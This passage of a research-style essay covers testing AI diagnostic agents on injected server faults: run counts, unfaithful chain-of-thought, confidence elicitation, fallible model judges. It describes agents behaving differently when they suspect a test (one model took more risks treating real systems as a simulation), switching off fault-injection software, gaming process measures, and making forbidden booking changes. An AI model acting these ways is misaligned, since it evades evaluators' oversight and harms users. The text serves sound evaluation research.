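| 2 | Search the new servers' logs | Timeouts; the agent writes that the release is the cause | No |
| 3 | Graph the new servers' response times | Slow | No |
| 4 | Compare old and new servers | Equally slow | Yes |
| 5 | Count failed payments on the new servers | They have risen | No |
| 6 | Roll back the release | Rollback completes | Action |
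| 7 | Check the error rate again | Unchanged | Yes |
| 8 | Inspect the database connections | All in use, under a recently lowered limit; the agent blames the limit | Yes |
| 9 | Restore the old limit | Service recovers | Action |

The agent named the release as the cause at step 2 without testing any other. Three of its seven queries (43%) were discriminating tests, but only one of the five it ran before the rollback was. It changed its diagnosis at step 8, four steps after decisive contrary evidence arrived.

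Suppose a copy of the agent, questioned just before the rollback, gives the release a 70% probability of being the cause. With the priors and likelihoods from the earlier checkout example, the probability should be only about 9%. A rollback in that example made sense above 33%, so the agent acted consistently with an estimate that the evidence did not support. Telling this agent to be more careful about rollbacks would not address the main problem, which is that it ignored the server comparison.

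If 2,600 requests failed or were slow during the run, compared with an average of 4,000 without an agent, the net harm is 65%. Customers were better off than with no agent, and the final diagnosis was correct. A test that scored only the outcome would count this run as a clear success.

One run can't show whether the agent anchored on the message about the release, because the agent might have suspected the release anyway. Researchers therefore need many runs of all three versions.

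### How many runs the test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in correct diagnoses from 70% to 60%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). For two independent groups, the number of runs in each is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.6 and p is their average, 0.65. The result is about 356 runs per version.

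Those runs must be independent, but repeated runs of the same fault are not, because an agent that fails to consider the database limit once will probably fail to consider it again. If researchers run each fault m times, they must multiply the required number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r measures how alike the results for one fault are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With four runs per fault and r at 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5, so each version needs 890 runs instead of 356, spread over about 223 faults. If r is 1, repeats add no information and the test needs 356 different faults.

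Testing the agent on the same faults with and without the distractor can reduce the number of runs needed, because it removes differences in difficulty. Suppose the agent is right only without the distractor on 15% of faults, right only with it on 5%, and gets the same result both times on the rest. McNemar's test, which compares such pairs, needs about 155 faults with one run in each version, or 310 runs instead of the 712 needed without pairing. If the agent's results in the two versions were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of runs.

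Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If 20% of faults again gave different results, detecting a gap of five points between early and late distractors would require about 626 faults. By the formula that Al Essa and colleagues used to plan their experiment, they would have needed about 176 students, not 58, to detect the 0.06 gap they found. The lack of a significant difference in their experiment is therefore weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

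Testing a remedy takes even more faults. To show that a new prompt halves a ten-point loss, researchers would need about 1,200, assuming that the losses with and without the prompt vary independently.

SREGym's 90 problems are too few for any of these comparisons. Clark and colleagues calculate that their software could create 3,623 combinations of a fault and a component, but 3,475 of these come from applying 25 kinds of fault to 139 programs. An agent that misunderstands one kind of fault will probably fail on many programs, so the analysis should also group results by kind.

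### When written reasoning hides the real influence

The measures depend partly on when the agent writes that it has found the cause, but a model's written reasoning may not show what led to its choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, researchers put an answer in the prompt, and models often adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are old, and the paper cites a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Still, a diagnostic agent could blame the release because the alert mentioned it, then cite timeouts as its reason.

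The three versions of each fault partly solve this problem. If agents blame the release more often when the message comes early than when it comes late, the message's position influenced them, even if they don't mention it. Barez and colleagues recommend this kind of controlled change for detecting hidden influences on an answer. This method works less well for shortcuts that agents don't write down, such as recognizing a familiar fault, which may leave no trace outside the model's internal calculations.

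An agent's stated decisions may be a better guide to what it will do than its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carry out the decisions they state but draw wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. Software that scores a run should therefore look for statements such as "the release is the cause" and not try to judge the argument before them.

Researchers can also edit an agent's reasoning and see what changes, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does by inserting errors. They could stop a run, change the suspected cause in the agent's notes from "release" to "database", and let the agent continue. If its next queries stay the same, the notes probably weren't guiding them.

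Researchers can also examine the model's internal state. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, argue that researchers must alter the internal activity and check whether the answer changes, because a resemblance between that activity and the written reasoning is not enough. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions to try to detect when it had settled. When the model's internal states at the fourth step were more alike across runs, the rest of the investigation varied less. But the states were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right (average similarity 0.93 and 0.90), so the method can detect that an agent has settled but not whether it settled too soon.

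### Asking for probabilities without changing the run

Asking an agent for its confidence may change what it does next. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), asking for confidence scores made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found no effect on accuracy, but nobody challenged its models' answers. *Nudgeability* (2026) tested the effect of inserting a single sentence into a model's reasoning. Compared with a sentence of confidence, a sentence of doubt made models more likely to use a tool instead of answering directly, by a median of 20.6 percentage points.

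Testers can question an agent without affecting its run by asking a copy instead. Zhang and colleagues duplicated the conversation at each step, added their question to the copy and discarded the copy after it answered, so the question never entered the agent's own context. However, the question might lead the copy to identify something it would otherwise have missed, as may have happened when Anthropic questioned copies of Claude Mythos 5.

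An agent's stated probabilities may also not fully reflect what drives its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a disease and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions contained information about the disease that the probabilities left out, though only a little for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that stated probabilities show the direction of a belief but do not translate exactly into actions. Stated probabilities are therefore more reliable for checking whether an agent's belief fell after contrary evidence than for deciding whether a stated 70% was above or below a threshold.

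The confidence an agent reports just before it acts needs careful interpretation. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and their confidence in it, and later asked whether they would give that answer to a user or withhold it. Confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models without extended reasoning, confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

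An agent about to restart a database may report high confidence because it is ready to act, not because its evidence is strong. After each query, researchers should ask the agent for the probability of every listed cause and compare how its probabilities change with how the Bayesian program's change.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Some scoring requires interpretation, such as deciding whether "the new build is misbehaving" names the release as the cause. Researchers usually give this work to a language model, and a second model may not catch the first one's mistakes.

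Clark and colleagues had three models and a human expert judge the same 100 diagnoses. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the expert on 15 and Kimi K2.5 on 12, but the two models disagreed with each other on only three, so GPT-5.4 must have shared all 12 of Kimi K2.5's disagreements with the expert. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, disagreed with the expert on five, and GPT-5.4 sided with Claude on four of them. Clark and colleagues take the models' agreement as a sign that their checklist produces stable verdicts. It may, but if the expert was right, adding GPT-5.4 as a second judge would have exposed only one of Claude's five errors.

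In 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and shop customers, Im found a more serious blind spot in a model judge. The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of the conversations but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the rules. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it could read, and a stronger model passed six. When given the company's rules, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

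A simple check caught all 11 by testing whether the agent had changed anything when it should not have. The check had an advantage because the benchmark supplied the correct decision for each task. The designers of a fault-injection test have the same advantage, so ordinary software should score every action, query and delay. A model judge should only match the agent's wording to the causes listed in advance, without seeing which one is correct. Two people should independently check a sample of its matches, including some from successful runs.

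### Agents that recognize or exploit the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that believes real customers are waiting. It could take more risks because nothing seems to be at stake, or fewer because it expects its actions to affect its score. Mythos 5 took more risks when it treated real systems as part of a simulation. To measure the effect, researchers could introduce the same faults into two systems, one with obviously artificial names and one with realistic names, traffic and history. If the agent restarts programs more readily in the artificial system, its results there do not reliably predict its behaviour on live systems.

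Some agents could also detect parts of the test setup. Clark and colleagues point out that AIOpsLab and ITBench create faults with visible programs, which an agent can find and switch off. SREGym hides this software from the agent. The messages in the three-version design should also be hard to recognize as part of the test, because an agent that noticed a message after every fifth query might start treating messages as part of a puzzle. Their timing should vary between faults but stay the same across the three versions of each fault.

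An agent that knew about the process measures could exploit them by running the server comparison and ignoring its result, or by reporting low confidence before every action. Developers should therefore use different measures and faults for training and testing. They should also check that agents with better process scores still diagnose more new faults correctly. If that link disappears after training, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the measures without investigating better.

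### Faults that models have already seen

A model may recognize a published fault and name its cause without investigating. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided Wason's original number task partly for this reason. SREGym's code and problems are also public, and Clark and colleagues want to use it to train agents. Memorized faults would make premature closure look harmless, because an agent that stopped after one query would usually be right.

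The 90 published problems cover only 2.5% of the fault and component combinations that SREGym can create, so researchers could easily create new problems and keep them private. But moving a known fault to another program may not be enough if the model has learned to suspect that kind of fault. Some private cases should use kinds of fault that no public benchmark contains.

An agent may do worse on the private faults because they are harder. Researchers can check this by running both sets with an older model whose training ended before the public set appeared. If the older model scores 50% on both and a newer one scores 85% on the public faults but 60% on the private ones, the newer model has probably learned the public faults.
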